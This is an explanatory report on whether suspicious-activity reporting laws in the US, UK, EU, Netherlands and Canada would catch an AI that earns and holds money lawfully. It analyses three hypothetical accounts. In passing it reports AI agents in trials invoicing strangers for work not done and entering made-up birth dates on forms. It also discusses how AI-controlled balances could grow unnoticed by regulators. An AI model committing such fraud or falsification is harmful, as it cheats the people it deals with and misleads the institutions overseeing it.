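# Whether lawful earning by an AI falls under suspicious-activity reporting laws

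## What do suspicious-activity laws require, and what is lawful earning by an AI?

Banks in most countries are legally required to tell the government when a customer's payments look criminal. They do this by filing a confidential suspicious activity report (SAR), which many countries call a suspicious transaction report. The duty also applies to payment firms, casinos and other businesses that vary by country, and any business that has it is called a reporting institution. The reports go to a financial intelligence unit (FIU), the national agency that analyses them. In the United States, the FIU is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, and the main statute is the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), which Congress passed in 1970 and has amended many times.

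Congress wrote that statute in 1970 with human customers in mind and had no reason to consider what a bank should do about an AI that earns money lawfully. AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, now operate bank accounts and debit cards and sell to customers.

### How a report comes about

When a customer opens an account, the bank takes their name, address, date of birth and identity number and checks them against documents or databases. If the customer is a company, the bank usually also asks which human ultimately owns or controls it (the "beneficial owner") and what sort of payments to expect. These answers matter later because much of what a bank finds suspicious is activity that doesn't match what the customer told it.

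From then on, software monitors the payments for patterns such as repeated cash deposits just under a reporting limit, or money sent abroad within hours of arriving. A match produces an alert, which an analyst reviews. The analyst may ask the customer for an invoice or a contract, and closes most alerts after finding an ordinary explanation.

If no explanation holds up, the bank files a suspicious-activity report. In the United States, it normally has 30 days from detecting the facts to do so. The report includes names, accounts, amounts and a description of what looked wrong. The bank may not tell the customer about the report, and in many countries doing so is a crime. Filing does not freeze the account or accuse anyone in court, and the bank need not prove that a crime took place. Statutes differ between countries on how closely the bank's suspicion must be tied to a crime.

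FinCEN, the US FIU, then stores the filings centrally, analyses them and passes the results to agencies that investigate white-collar crime, drug trafficking and terrorism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN)* (2026). It also exchanges information with foreign FIUs through the Egmont Group. FinCEN received almost 28 million BSA filings in the 2024 fiscal year, including routine reports on large cash payments as well as SARs. Its budget the following year was about $299.5 million, or roughly eleven dollars per filing. With that budget, most filings probably stay in the database until an investigator searches for a name.

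### Why the system looks for crime

Governments created suspicious-activity reporting to catch the proceeds of crime, especially drug money. Police could arrest street dealers without reaching the people who kept the profits, but those profits had to pass through a bank at some point. Money laundering is the offence of disguising or handling such proceeds. It requires an earlier crime that produced them, which lawyers call the predicate offence.

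After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress amended the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) to target terrorist financing. The Congressional Research Service quotes Him Das, a former acting director of FinCEN, who described the early versions of the BSA as "laser-focused on countering drug-related financial flows" and the post-2001 amendments as aimed at groups like al Qaida. Terrorist money does not fit the laundering model because it may be legally earned. If a man sends part of his wages to a bomb-maker, the wrong lies in where the money goes. Sanctions evasion can look similar, since the goods and the cash may both be legitimate and only the recipient forbidden.

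Reporting institutions already report clean money in some cases, but in each of them some law forbids the payment. Congress widened the purpose of the BSA again in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 to include protecting national security, but the stated target was still illicit financial activity. Current pressure in Washington is for less reporting on ordinary customers. FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, told a House subcommittee in September 2025 that the rules should let firms give lower risks less attention.

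### What counts as lawful earning by an AI

Lawful AI-controlled accumulation means that an AI system earns and holds money and makes the decisions, with no law broken at any step. Both "holds" and "makes the decisions" need careful definition.

An AI cannot own a bank balance, since AI agents cannot legally hold assets today, according to Pearson's essay *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*. Gong (2026) writes in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that the legal principal remains a human or an institution even when software acts. An AI that "holds" money therefore controls a bank account or crypto wallet, while any legal title belongs to someone else.

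*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security risks in commerce by AI agents, distinguishes four levels of AI control over transactions. At level 0 the AI only advises. At level 1 it carries out pre-approved kinds of transaction and humans approve the exceptions. At level 2 it transacts broadly within a policy that humans review periodically. At level 3 humans set only high-level goals and constraints, and nobody oversees individual transactions. Lawful AI-controlled accumulation begins around level 3, and it also includes a case the scale leaves out, where the humans who set the goals are gone.

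The definition of lawful earning excludes fraud and theft committed with or by an AI, which current law already covers. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, 2026) describes a September 2026 trial in which seven models each received $300, an unlocked computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. One model, Qwen 3.8, billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. The experimenters voided the invoices at once, and the seven models together earned nothing. If anyone had paid, a bank that noticed would have had ordinary invoice fraud to report. As a quick check, if the same payments would still trouble the bank with a human freelancer in the AI's place, the AI's involvement is irrelevant.

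### What AI agents earn and hold so far

AI agents demonstrably hold and spend money. There is little evidence that they earn much of it, and most of that evidence comes from firms that build or test the agents.

Much of the record of AI earning comes from Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reported that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular human intervention. By December, loss-making weeks had largely disappeared at the office shop that Andon Labs ran with the AI developer Anthropic, and the shop had spread to three cities, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). The AI shopkeeper still could not pay suppliers itself, because Anthropic wanted a human to check every purchase.

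Not every later venture kept that check. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a San Francisco shop and a Swedish café that Andon Labs runs with no human decision-makers, though the company formally employs the shop's two workers. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Labs page in the voice of the AI that manages a shop, lists the bank account, procurement and hiring among the things the AI controls.

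The newest trial is the most useful because it tested leading models with real money and reported their losses. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* covers fifteen online businesses, five each for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All fifteen lost money, from $18 to $503 each. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000 of capital, a US bank account, a debit card and an account with the payment processor Stripe. In 77 hours the businesses made twelve sales worth $825.91 and lost a total of $2,742, before the cost of computing. OpenAI's model lost the least but sold nothing, while Anthropic's made eleven of the twelve sales and spent heavily on advertising.

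These losses cover only three days, so they are weak evidence of what an agent could earn in a year. Models have done better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where a model runs a vending business with no real customers for a simulated year, the best model finished with an average of about $15,500.

*Robot Money and the Financial System for AI*, by Lex, reported that a service called Polsia hosted 4,000 "autonomous companies" and had revenue running at $3.5 million a year. Polsia charges $50 a month plus 20% of what each company makes. If all 4,000 paid the list price, subscriptions would supply $2.4 million of Polsia's revenue. The remaining $1.1 million would imply sales of about $5.5 million a year, or under $1,400 per company. This is a rough inference from published figures, and a few companies could earn far more than the average.

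Tools that let AI agents hold and spend money are developing faster than the agents' earnings. Meow's *Why Every Bank Account Will Be Opened by an AI Agent* advertises a service that lets an agent open a business bank account, help its user through the identity checks, issue cards and pay contractors, though a human still has to pass the checks. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes an earlier trial in which an agent ran an existing phone app with $250 in a Meow checking account and another $100 on a virtual card. After 24 hours, the agent had $250.50 left and no new revenue.

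Larger firms are building payment standards for AI agents. *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, by Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues, lists Google's Agent Payments Protocol, Coinbase's x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol from Stripe and Tempo, and notes that Visa and Mastercard have announced their own plans. With x402, a program requests a paid web resource, receives a price and payment instructions, pays without needing a person's approval, and repeats the request.

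Crypto wallets give an AI the most direct control over money. Mao and colleagues describe OpenClaw, a free software framework in which a language model can itself control the private keys that move a wallet's funds. They also cite a figure of over $3 million in agent-to-agent transactions on one platform, but note that it is unaudited. Gong explains that such experiments are concentrated in crypto because a software-controlled address can transact on a public blockchain without a human-facing account. In conventional finance, somebody must open an account and pass anti-money-laundering screening before an agent can act as a counterparty.

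Pearson argues that money is useful to an AI agent whatever its goal, because it buys computing power, hardware and human labour, and that an agent with a growing balance no human controls can therefore do more without anyone a court could hold responsible. People who worry about this want governments to see such balances while they are small, and banks already monitor accounts and report on them.

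### Three accounts

Three hypothetical accounts illustrate the problem. Each belongs to a small software company where an AI does the work, and receives $40,000 a month by bank transfer from business customers, who get working code in return. Two or three human contractors would bill about that much at $100 an hour, but it is far more than any AI-run business in the trials above has made.

- In account A, the bank has identified the owner, and the owner supervises the AI. She reads the contracts, approves the spending and can stop the work on any day she likes.
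- In account B, the bank has also identified the owner, and its records are accurate. But some months ago she stopped supervising. The AI now picks the customers, sets the prices, pays for its own computing and lets the rest build up. If it spends $5,000 a month, the balance grows by $420,000 a year.
- In account C, a validly formed company had one human manager, who opened the account and answered every question truthfully. The manager then died and nobody took over. The AI still has its access and carries on trading. Nobody lied to the bank, because each statement was true when the manager made it.

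Accounts B and C show two stages in an agent becoming what Pearson calls "untethered", meaning that nobody can usefully trace its actions to an accountable person or institution. B still has an accountable person who can be asked about it. Pearson's examples of how an agent becomes untethered include a creator who intends to monitor it but dies or disappears, which is close to C.

In all three cases, no law is broken at any point. Taxes are paid, the work needs no licence, no customer is under sanctions, and the bank's terms allow software to operate the account. This assumption isolates the effect of who makes the decisions, but it is a demanding one. In Anthropic's office shop, the AI was ready to sign a contract locking in the price of onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 statute bans onion futures, and it offered a would-be security guard less than California's minimum wage.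 Faisal reports that in the fifteen-business trial, Google's model twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, while Anthropic's refused to enter one. In B and C, there is no employee to object.

The three accounts could look identical to the bank, with the same customers, amounts and invoices. If nothing else is wrong, does the absence of a human decision-maker require the bank to report B or C, or even permit it to?

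## Does the US test for suspicious transactions reach an AI that earns legally?

In the United States, the answer depends on a test that FinCEN adopted in 1996 and has hardly reworded since. The current text for banks appears in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* (eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations). A bank must file a SAR on a transaction of at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of the following:

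- the money comes from illegal activity, or someone is moving it to hide money that does (the illegal-funds trigger);
- someone designed the transaction to evade the BSA's own requirements (the evasion trigger);
- the transaction has no evident purpose, or is out of character for the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation (the unexplained-transaction trigger).

An AI that earns lawfully avoids the first two triggers almost by definition. The unexplained-transaction trigger is harder to rule out because a transaction can meet its terms without the bank suspecting any particular crime.

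### The floor and the standard of suspicion

The draft rule that FinCEN published in the Federal Register (1995) had no minimum amount, and many commenters asked for one. FinCEN added the $5,000 floor in the final rule, *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations; Requirement To Report Suspicious Transactions* (1996), and explained in the preamble that a floor would cut the reporting burden and match the thresholds that bank supervisors already used. Related payments count together, so a business can cross the floor on small invoices. At $40,000 a month each, accounts A, B and C would cross it within four days, but no business in the fifteen-business trial described earlier took in enough to reach it.

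The reporting floor applies to transactions, which FinCEN defined in 1996 as purchases, deposits, withdrawals, transfers, loans and other movements of money or assets. Growth in an account's balance is not itself a transaction. If account B holds $420,000 more at the end of a year than at the start, the bank has nothing to report unless it finds something wrong with the payments in or out. People who worry about AI systems accumulating wealth care mostly about the balance, which this rule does not cover.

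Some commenters on the 1995 draft also questioned the words "has reason to suspect", because they wanted to limit when the rule would treat a bank as knowing something. FinCEN kept the words to bring in "a concept of due diligence". A bank therefore cannot avoid the duty to report by declining to look at the information in its own systems.

Those systems can now sometimes show that software is operating an account. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) reported in October that banks had detected personal AI agents inside customers' accounts. Detection is probably patchy, though. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) quotes two industry leaders who said that banks' fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer. Detecting an AI shows a bank only who or what is operating the account, and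 the bank still needs one of the three triggers before it must report.

### Criminal money and evasion

The illegal-funds trigger does not cover a company that hides an AI's control of lawfully earned money. The rule refers to disguising the "ownership, nature, source, location, or control of such funds or assets", where "such" means derived from illegal activities. The concealment must also be part of a plan to break federal law or avoid a reporting requirement. A company that lies to its bank may still commit a separate offence.

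Commenters asked whether "illegal" meant illegal under any law, so FinCEN narrowed the trigger further, to violations of federal law, before adopting it. A state crime can still matter because it can be the predicate offence for federal money laundering.

The evasion trigger mostly concerns cash. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and some customers split their deposits to stay under that figure, a practice called structuring. Accounts A, B and C receive only bank transfers, which do not count as cash transactions, so they have no cash deposits to split.

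An AI could still meet this trigger in other ways. When FinCEN extended suspicious-transaction reporting to money transmitters (Federal Register, 2000), financial firms had to keep records of transfers above $3,000. An AI that split a $9,000 transfer into four to avoid such a record would give its bank reason to suspect evasion, and its conduct would no longer be lawful earning.

### The trigger that does not mention a crime

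The unexplained-transaction trigger covers a transaction that has "no business or apparent lawful purpose" or one in which "the particular customer" would not normally be expected to engage. In both cases, the trigger applies only if the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the available facts, including the background and possible purpose of the transaction. The words "in each case" in the 1995 draft made clear that this condition covered both, and nothing in the final preamble suggests that FinCEN meant to change that.

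This trigger departed from earlier practice. FinCEN recounted in the Federal Register in 1995 that banks sent criminal referral forms to several agencies when they found "known or suspected violations of federal law". For activity that fell short of a suspected violation, some banks ticked a "suspicious" box on the cash report, and others telephoned an agency's local office. The new form, introduced in 1996, was meant to gather all of these reports in one place, including those about activity that fell short of a suspected violation.

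Some of the 30 commenters objected to reporting transactions that nobody could definitively link to wrongdoing. FinCEN replied that some transactions depart so far from normal practice that they "legitimately can and should raise suspicions of possible illegality". It reasoned that money laundering consists of apparently lawful steps, such as opening accounts, wiring funds and reinvesting them, and that a skilled launderer spreads those steps over several banks so that no single bank sees them all. Banks would therefore rarely report anything if they had to identify the crime first.

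This reply supports both sides of the argument about AI. It confirms that a bank may have to report a series of individually legal steps. But FinCEN justified the reports as a way to find hidden crime, so a transaction's oddness mattered as evidence of something else. Nothing in the reply suggests that a bank should report an odd transaction it has investigated and found harmless.

FinCEN also removed two phrases from the draft that would have made AI-run accounts easier to catch. One covered any transaction that "varies from the normal methods of financial commerce". A program that buys data from another program, with no person approving the price, arguably does that every time. FinCEN deleted the phrase because it gave banks too little guidance and because "no business purpose" already covered whatever was relevant in it. Because of that overlap, the deletion narrowed the rule less than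 it might seem.

The other deleted phrase let a bank compare a transaction with what it would expect from a "class of customer". Under that wording, a bank could have compared account B with other small software companies and asked why account B pays no wages. Commenters feared that banks would compare groups of people by their personal characteristics, and FinCEN removed the phrase. The bank now has to ask what it would expect from this particular customer, and the answer comes largely from what the customer has told it.

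### Would an AI-run business look suspicious?

The best argument for yes uses a slightly altered version of account B. Suppose the owner told the bank, truthfully, that she was starting a one-person software consultancy and expected about $10,000 a month. A year later the account receives $40,000 a month. Payments come and go at all hours, including on public holidays. There is no payroll, and the only regular expense is cloud computing. At $100 an hour, one person would have to bill 400 hours a month to earn $40,000, more than 13 hours every day.

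One of FinCEN's examples from 1996, payments "not commensurate with the stated business" of the customer, fits an AI's lawful earnings well. A criminal using a sham software company, with invoices for code that nobody wrote, could produce the same records. The bank cannot tell the two apart from the payments, and its due-diligence standard means it should find out which it is dealing with. If it asks and gets no sensible answer, it must file a suspicious activity report.

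The argument against applying the test to such an AI starts from the word "purpose". Selling software is a business purpose, and buying computing power to write the software is an ordinary cost of that business. Each payment into the account comes from a customer who wanted working code and received it. The rule concerns the purpose of the transaction and does not require a human to have chosen that purpose.

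Once the bank learns that an AI does the work, the activity no longer conflicts with the customer's profile, because that fact explains the volume, the hours and the missing payroll. In 2000, FinCEN wrote in the Federal Register that not all transactions needing extra scrutiny are reportable, since the scrutiny may turn up a reasonable explanation. After the bank updates its records, $40,000 a month matches what it expects from this customer.

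An AI may explain the code, but it does not explain why the owner never touches the profits. That makes account B strange, but it is a weaker reason to think the rule applies, because plenty of companies retain their earnings and leaving money in an account is not a transaction.

When FinCEN was writing the 2000 rule, a commenter asked whether a firm would have to report a customer merely because it suspected that the customer was an undocumented foreign national. FinCEN said no, because the money might have been a gift, and even if it came from a job, working without papers was not necessarily a violation of law. Similarly, the fact that an AI is behind the money does not show that the money came from a crime.

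The comparison is limited because FinCEN was interpreting the illegal-funds trigger for money transmitters and similar firms. Official attitudes to status may also be shifting. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes a proposal that would change what banks collect about the owners of business accounts, and part of it concerns immigration status. But a duty to record a status would not require banks to report everyone who has it.

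The case against reporting seems clearly stronger whenever the bank knows that an AI runs the company, because the case for reporting depends on the bank not knowing this. An owner who tells her bank about the AI therefore makes a report less likely than if she had kept quiet. Anyone designing a rule to find AI-controlled wealth would instead want honest disclosure to bring accounts to the government's attention.

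The trigger will probably also catch fewer AI-run accounts over time. In 1995 FinCEN justified relying on banks by saying that their staff have a better sense than officials of which transactions lack commercial justification. That sense comes from experience, so an account with no payroll and sales at 3 a.m. may look odd to an analyst in 2026 but will soon look normal if such businesses become common.

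### The version for money transmitters

Money transmitters and sellers of money orders or traveler's checks, which US law groups under "money services businesses", follow a different version of the test. According to eCFR's *Reports by money services businesses of suspicious transactions*, they must report suspicious transactions of $2,000 or more and consider whether a transaction belongs to a suspicious pattern. They also have a fourth trigger, use of the business "to facilitate criminal activity". FinCEN's *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations* (2003) extended this trigger to all money services businesses covered by the rule.

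The rule for businesses that sell money orders and send remittances has no clause about what a particular customer would normally do. FinCEN explained how these businesses differ from banks when it proposed the rule in the Federal Register (1997). Customers bought a money order or sent a remittance and left, so the businesses generally had no continuing accounts and found it harder to judge what was unusual. To help them, the proposal listed ten examples of suspicious patterns, such as several remittances to the same city bought at about the same time.

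FinCEN dropped the examples from the final text in 2000 after some commenters warned that examiners might misapply them. It also raised the proposed $500 reporting threshold, because people in large cities often buy more than $500 of money orders in a day to pay rent and utilities. It kept the new threshold under $3,000 so that firms would still report customers who split payments to avoid the record-keeping rules.

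For an AI-run business, the lower reporting threshold for money transmitters matters less than the absence of a clause about what is normal for the customer. If account B were at a money transmitter, a mismatch with the owner's profile would not by itself trigger a report. The firm would have to conclude that the payments served no business or apparent lawful purpose, which is hard to say of software sales. However, FinCEN's original reason for the difference has weakened, since many payment apps now hold customers' balances for years and have about as much information on their habits as a bank does.

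### Accounts A, B and C

The table applies each step of the bank rule to the three accounts as first described, with accurate records and no law broken.

| Step | A: owner supervises | B: owner has stopped supervising | C: manager has died |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least $5,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Money from illegal activity | No | No | No |
| Designed to evade BSA requirements | No | No | No |
| No business or apparent lawful purpose | No, it sells software | No, it sells software | No, it sells software |
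| Out of character for this customer | No | Only if the payments outgrow the bank's records | Only if the payments outgrow the bank's records |
| Source of an explanation if the bank asks | The owner | The owner | Contracts and invoices, but no human manager |
| Must the bank report? | No | No | Not on the payments alone; probably yes if questions about the company go unanswered |

Account A is straightforward. If an alert goes off, the owner answers the bank's questions and the analyst closes it.

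The test gives the same result for Account B, which is more surprising. The customers, amounts and invoices did not change when the owner stopped supervising, and no step in the rule takes account of her withdrawal. If the business later outgrows its profile and the bank calls, she can truthfully say that she lets an AI run it. The bank may not like the answer and might close the account, but it would have an explanation for the payments.

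Account C is less stable. The company remains the bank's customer even though its manager is dead, and the bank has no reason to ask questions while the payments continue as before. If it does ask, the AI can explain every payment with contracts and invoices, but it cannot produce a living manager.

What happens next depends on how the AI responds. FinCEN wrote in 1996 that a bank should file a report if a customer refuses to give information needed for required records, or gives information that the bank determines to be false. Silence about who runs the company could therefore lead to a report, and a message in the dead manager's name would too. Neither the rule nor its preamble addresses an AI that tells the bank the whole truth. The unexplained-transaction trigger would arguably not apply, because the bank would know why the money was arriving. In practice, a compliance officer who learned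 that nobody was in charge of a company would probably look for a reason to file, and the rule allows voluntary reports on possible violations of law.

### What the October 2025 guidance changed

Whether a bank investigates accounts like these depends partly on what its examiners expect. FinCEN and four banking regulators addressed those expectations in FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025). By its own terms, the document does not alter any legal requirement, so the three triggers keep the same meaning, but it affects how much work a bank has to do related to them.

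FinCEN answered that cash transactions near the $10,000 limit do not require a SAR unless the bank has some reason to suspect evasion. A bank that has filed a SAR also doesn't have to carry out a separate review to see whether the activity has continued. In 2000, FinCEN had suggested that firms report continuing activity at least every 90 days, and many came to treat this as a requirement. That cycle is optional, and a bank that follows it files its follow-up report 150 days after first detecting the activity. Finally, a bank doesn't have to record why it decided not to file a SAR.

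The last answer probably matters most for AI-run accounts. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), FinCEN had only encouraged such records, but examiners often demanded detailed ones. The law firm adds that enforcement lawyers sometimes second-guessed decisions that banks had not exhaustively justified, so banks spent heavily on explaining why activity was not suspicious. FinCEN now says a short statement will usually be enough for a bank that chooses to keep a record.

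If an analyst looks into account B, learns that an AI runs the business, and closes the alert, the bank's record of that decision may be the only written evidence that anyone noticed the account. The bank can now write one sentence or keep no record. WilmerHale expects many firms to still keep some record, for quality control among other reasons. But a supervisor could not rely on banks' files to learn how many AI-run businesses they had examined and cleared.

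Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025) draws a broader conclusion from the guidance, that a duty to file arises only where there is knowledge, suspicion or reason to suspect unlawful activity. If that is right, lawful earning by an AI is outside the rule altogether. The FAQ itself doesn't go that far. It addresses a question about structuring, and it describes evasion as one criterion "among other criteria". The wording of the unexplained-transaction trigger still doesn't mention crime, although Orrick's reading fits the reason FinCEN gave for the trigger in 1996.

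The Treasury's stated aim was fewer low-value reports. In the announcement from FinCEN (2025), Under Secretary John Hurley said that SARs should not work by "overwhelming the system with noise". In April 2026, FinCEN also proposed letting firms concentrate their compliance programmes on higher-risk activity (FinCEN, 2026). A bank that has set up a proper programme would generally face significant action only for "significant or systemic failures" in running it, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. The consultancy K2 Integrity points out that the proposal does not change the SAR requirements themselves.

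These changes make it less likely that FinCEN will learn about account B through a precautionary report. In 1996 the agency expected banks to file about 15,000 reports a year. Firms now file millions, partly because filing a needless report has been safer for a bank than failing to file a required one. An analyst with doubts about a software company that operates around the clock might once have reported it just to be safe. That motive weakens as examiners penalise banks less for a single missed report.

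## Would other countries' reporting rules catch it?

The American rule has one trigger that does not mention crime, which covers transactions with no evident purpose. Most other countries have no such trigger. Their banks must report when they suspect money laundering or some other offence, and lawful earning by an AI gives them no reason to suspect either. Dutch banks must also report some payments because of their size alone, and Australian banks must also report customers who may be lying about who they are.

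Whether anyone can act on a report depends on the bank's duty to file it and on what the law lets the FIU pass on to other agencies. A country can be strict about one and permissive about the other.

### Laws that require suspicion of a crime

Most national rules follow a standard from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that also assesses whether countries meet its anti-money-laundering standards. Its Recommendation 20 asks countries to make financial firms report when they suspect, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that "funds are the proceeds of a criminal activity, or are related to terrorist financing". FATF has amended its Recommendations many times, most recently in June 2026, but none of the changes it lists up to February 2025 affects Recommendation 20 (FATF 2012). Countries may require more of their banks, but Recommendation 20 does not call for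 reports on lawful earnings.

In the United Kingdom, *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, Section 330* (2002) makes it a crime for people who work in banks and other regulated businesses to suspect that someone "is engaged in money laundering" and not report it. They can also commit the offence by failing to suspect laundering when the facts in front of them should have made them suspicious. They report to an officer inside their own firm or to the National Crime Agency, which houses the UK's FIU.

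The duty therefore depends on what counts as money laundering. HMRC's *Economic Crime Supervision Handbook*, the British tax authority's internal manual, lists the laundering offences, which all involve hiding, moving, using or possessing "criminal property", or helping someone else to control it. Section 340 of the act defines criminal property as a person's benefit from criminal conduct, where whoever handles it knows or suspects that it is such a benefit. The money in accounts A, B and C comes from customers who paid for working code and got it. Nobody committed a crime to obtain it, so holding it isn't laundering, regardless of who or what controls the account.

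British law is broad in other ways. According to the official notes to the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, section 330 covers the proceeds of any criminal conduct, while the older offence covered only drug money. The Court of Appeal held in *R v Da Silva* (2006) that a person suspects something if they think there is a "more than fanciful" possibility of it. Since June 2021, prosecutors no longer think they must prove that anyone laundered money or planned to, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Revised CPS guidance on prosecuting the section 330 failure to disclose offence* (2021).

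A British banker therefore has good reason to report even on weak evidence. In the altered version of account B, a one-person consultancy earns far more than one person could bill. A compliance officer could easily think there is more than a fanciful possibility that the company is a sham, and would then have to report it. As in the United States, the suspicion ends once she learns that an AI writes the code for real customers.

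Parliament has also made exceptions for suspicions that come only from checks the government requires banks to make. Since October 2023, a banker commits no offence by failing to report a suspicion based only on a required immigration check. A similar exception, for checks on people who receive state benefits, took effect in February 2026. If a law made banks find out whether an AI controls an account, lawmakers would have to decide whether banks should report what they found, and both British precedents point away from a laundering report.

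Canadian banks have a duty much like the British one. Under Canada's Proceeds of Crime (Money Laundering) and Terrorist Financing Act, they must report a transaction when they have reasonable grounds to suspect it is related to a money laundering or terrorist financing offence. Parliament added sanctions evasion to these offences in 2024. The transactions in Accounts A and B would not meet this standard.

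### The European Union from July 2027

On 10 July 2027, one regulation will replace the reporting rules of all 27 EU member states. Article 69 (official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database) requires a bank to report any funds or activities that it suspects, or has good reason to suspect, are "the proceeds of criminal activity" or are linked to terrorist funding or any other crime. This is wider than FATF's minimum because it covers activities as well as funds, and it covers legally earned money linked to a crime, such as wages that someone is about to spend on stolen card numbers. There is no minimum amount, so even the tiny AI-run shops in the trials described earlier would not be exempt because of their size.

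The regulation still requires a crime. Springlex's *Article 69 Reporting of suspicions* (2024), an annotated copy of the article, shows that the regulation defines "criminal activity" by reference to a 2018 directive and adds fraud against the EU's finances, corruption and misappropriation. In most countries, the directive covers any offence that carries more than a year in prison. It also covers a list of named offences, which does not include earning money without human supervision.

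AI control could matter as evidence, though. Article 69 requires banks to base a suspicion on, among other things, "the characteristics of the customer", the pattern of the payments and whether they fit what the bank already knows. A separate annex lists signs of higher risk, including new or developing technologies and ownership structures that look unusual for the business. A bank could reasonably put account B in its higher-risk group on those grounds. It would then have to examine the account more closely, but it would find a software company with satisfied customers.

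Account C is harder because banks must report "suspicions arising from the inability to conduct customer due diligence", meaning the checks on who a customer is and what they do. Suppose the bank tries to update its file on company C and cannot find a living manager. On one reading, the bank must report the failed check itself. The wording better fits a narrower reading, in which the bank must report only if the failed check makes it suspicious, and Article 69 defines a suspicion by its link to crime. I expect the difference to matter little in practice, since a bank that cannot reach any human at a trading company will usually suspect something.

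The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) must issue guidelines on signs of suspicious activity by the same July 2027 date and update them periodically. Those guidelines are the easiest place in EU law to mention AI-run accounts. AMLA could tell banks that having no human in charge is a warning sign that a company may be, for example, a front for fraud. It could not make banks report an account that they had checked and found lawful, because guidelines cannot override the regulation.

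A report can also hurt a lawful customer more in the EU than in the US. Under Article 71, a bank must hold back a suspicious payment until it has reported it and followed any instructions from the FIU. If the FIU doesn't respond within three working days, the bank may assess the risks and go ahead. If an AI buys its computing power as it goes, a three-day hold on those payments could stop it working, even if the bank made the report only as a precaution.

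### The Dutch rule on unusual transactions

Dutch law has required banks to report "unusual" transactions since 1994, according to Officiële bekendmakingen's *Memorie van toelichting*. The FIU then decides which are suspicious. This division seems well suited to AI-run accounts, which may be odd without being criminal, though the official indicators of what is unusual are narrower than the word suggests.

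FIU-the Netherlands' *Banks*, its guide for the sector, lists six indicators, one subjective and five objective. The subjective indicator covers a transaction that the bank has "reason to believe may be related to money laundering or terrorist financing". A Dutch bank can therefore report on a weaker hunch than a British one, but the hunch must still be about laundering or terrorism. The FIU gives the example of customers who refuse to identify themselves, which could cover account C if nobody answers the bank's questions. A bank that understands account B has no reason to connect it with laundering or terrorism.

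The objective indicators require no judgment. Dutch banks must report, for example:

- an exchange of €10,000 or more in cash into another currency or into larger notes;
- a cash deposit of €10,000 or more onto a credit card or prepaid card;
- a credit card or prepaid card payment of €15,000 or more;
- a money transfer of €2,000 or more, with an exception where another reporting institution settles it.

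The last item almost certainly means remittances, the kind people send through a money transfer shop. If it covered ordinary bank transfers, Dutch banks would file far more than the roughly three million reports the FIU receives from all sectors each year. The customers of accounts A, B and C pay by ordinary transfer, so their payments would not trigger a report.

Other countries' reporting rules might catch the AI's spending. If the AI in account B bought a $20,000 server with a credit card, the bank would have to report the payment. It would also have to report the same purchase by the owner of account A, and neither report would show who made the decision.

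Dutch law used to have an indicator better suited to AI-controlled money, which required crypto firms to report every transaction of €15,000 or more. This would have included large payments from a wallet that an AI controlled through a Dutch firm. The indicator ended when the EU's crypto regulation began to apply to Dutch crypto firms on 30 December 2024. Many foreign crypto firms also stopped reporting in the Netherlands because they now report in their home country. Reports from the sector fell by 44% in 2025, to 327,826. The government had already dropped an indicator for payments involving high-risk countries in 2019, out of concern that the volume of reports would crowd out the useful ones, according to a decree in the official gazette (Staatsblad, 2019).

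### What happens to three million reports

FIU-the Netherlands received just over 3 million reports of unusual transactions in 2025 and declared 92,043 transactions suspicious, or about 3%, according to its *2025 Annual review* (2026). Objective indicators produced 60% of the reports but only about 13% of the transactions declared suspicious. Reports that firms filed because of their own suspicion were therefore roughly ten times as likely to reach investigators as reports they filed because of an amount. The comparison is rough because some firms bundle a hundred transactions into one report.

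About half of the transactions declared suspicious (47,047) concerned people whom investigators had already registered as suspects. An AI-run company whose owner has no police record would not come up in that search, so an FIU analyst would have to pick it out. At the end of 2025 the FIU had 114 full-time-equivalent staff, or one for every 26,000 reports.

The volume of reports can change greatly without any change in the law. Credit card companies filed 10,771 reports in 2023 and more than 420,000 in 2024, after the Dutch central bank told them to report all forms of fraud, including old cases. In 2025, a single money transfer firm pushed up the figures for its whole sector by adding two countries to its high-risk list and reporting every past transaction linked to them. Similarly, if one large payment firm decided to treat accounts without human supervision as high risk, the FIU might receive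 thousands of reports about them, although the firm would have to claim a possible link to crime in each one.

Those reports might also concern businesses outside the Netherlands. More than half of the transactions reported in 2025 had neither a Dutch sender nor a Dutch recipient. The FIU gives the example of an Italian online shop that uses a Dutch payment processor. When a German customer buys something, the Dutch firm monitors the payment and reports it if it looks unusual, and the FIU shares the report with Italy and Germany. An AI-run shop may therefore come under the reporting laws of both its bank's country and its payment processor's country.

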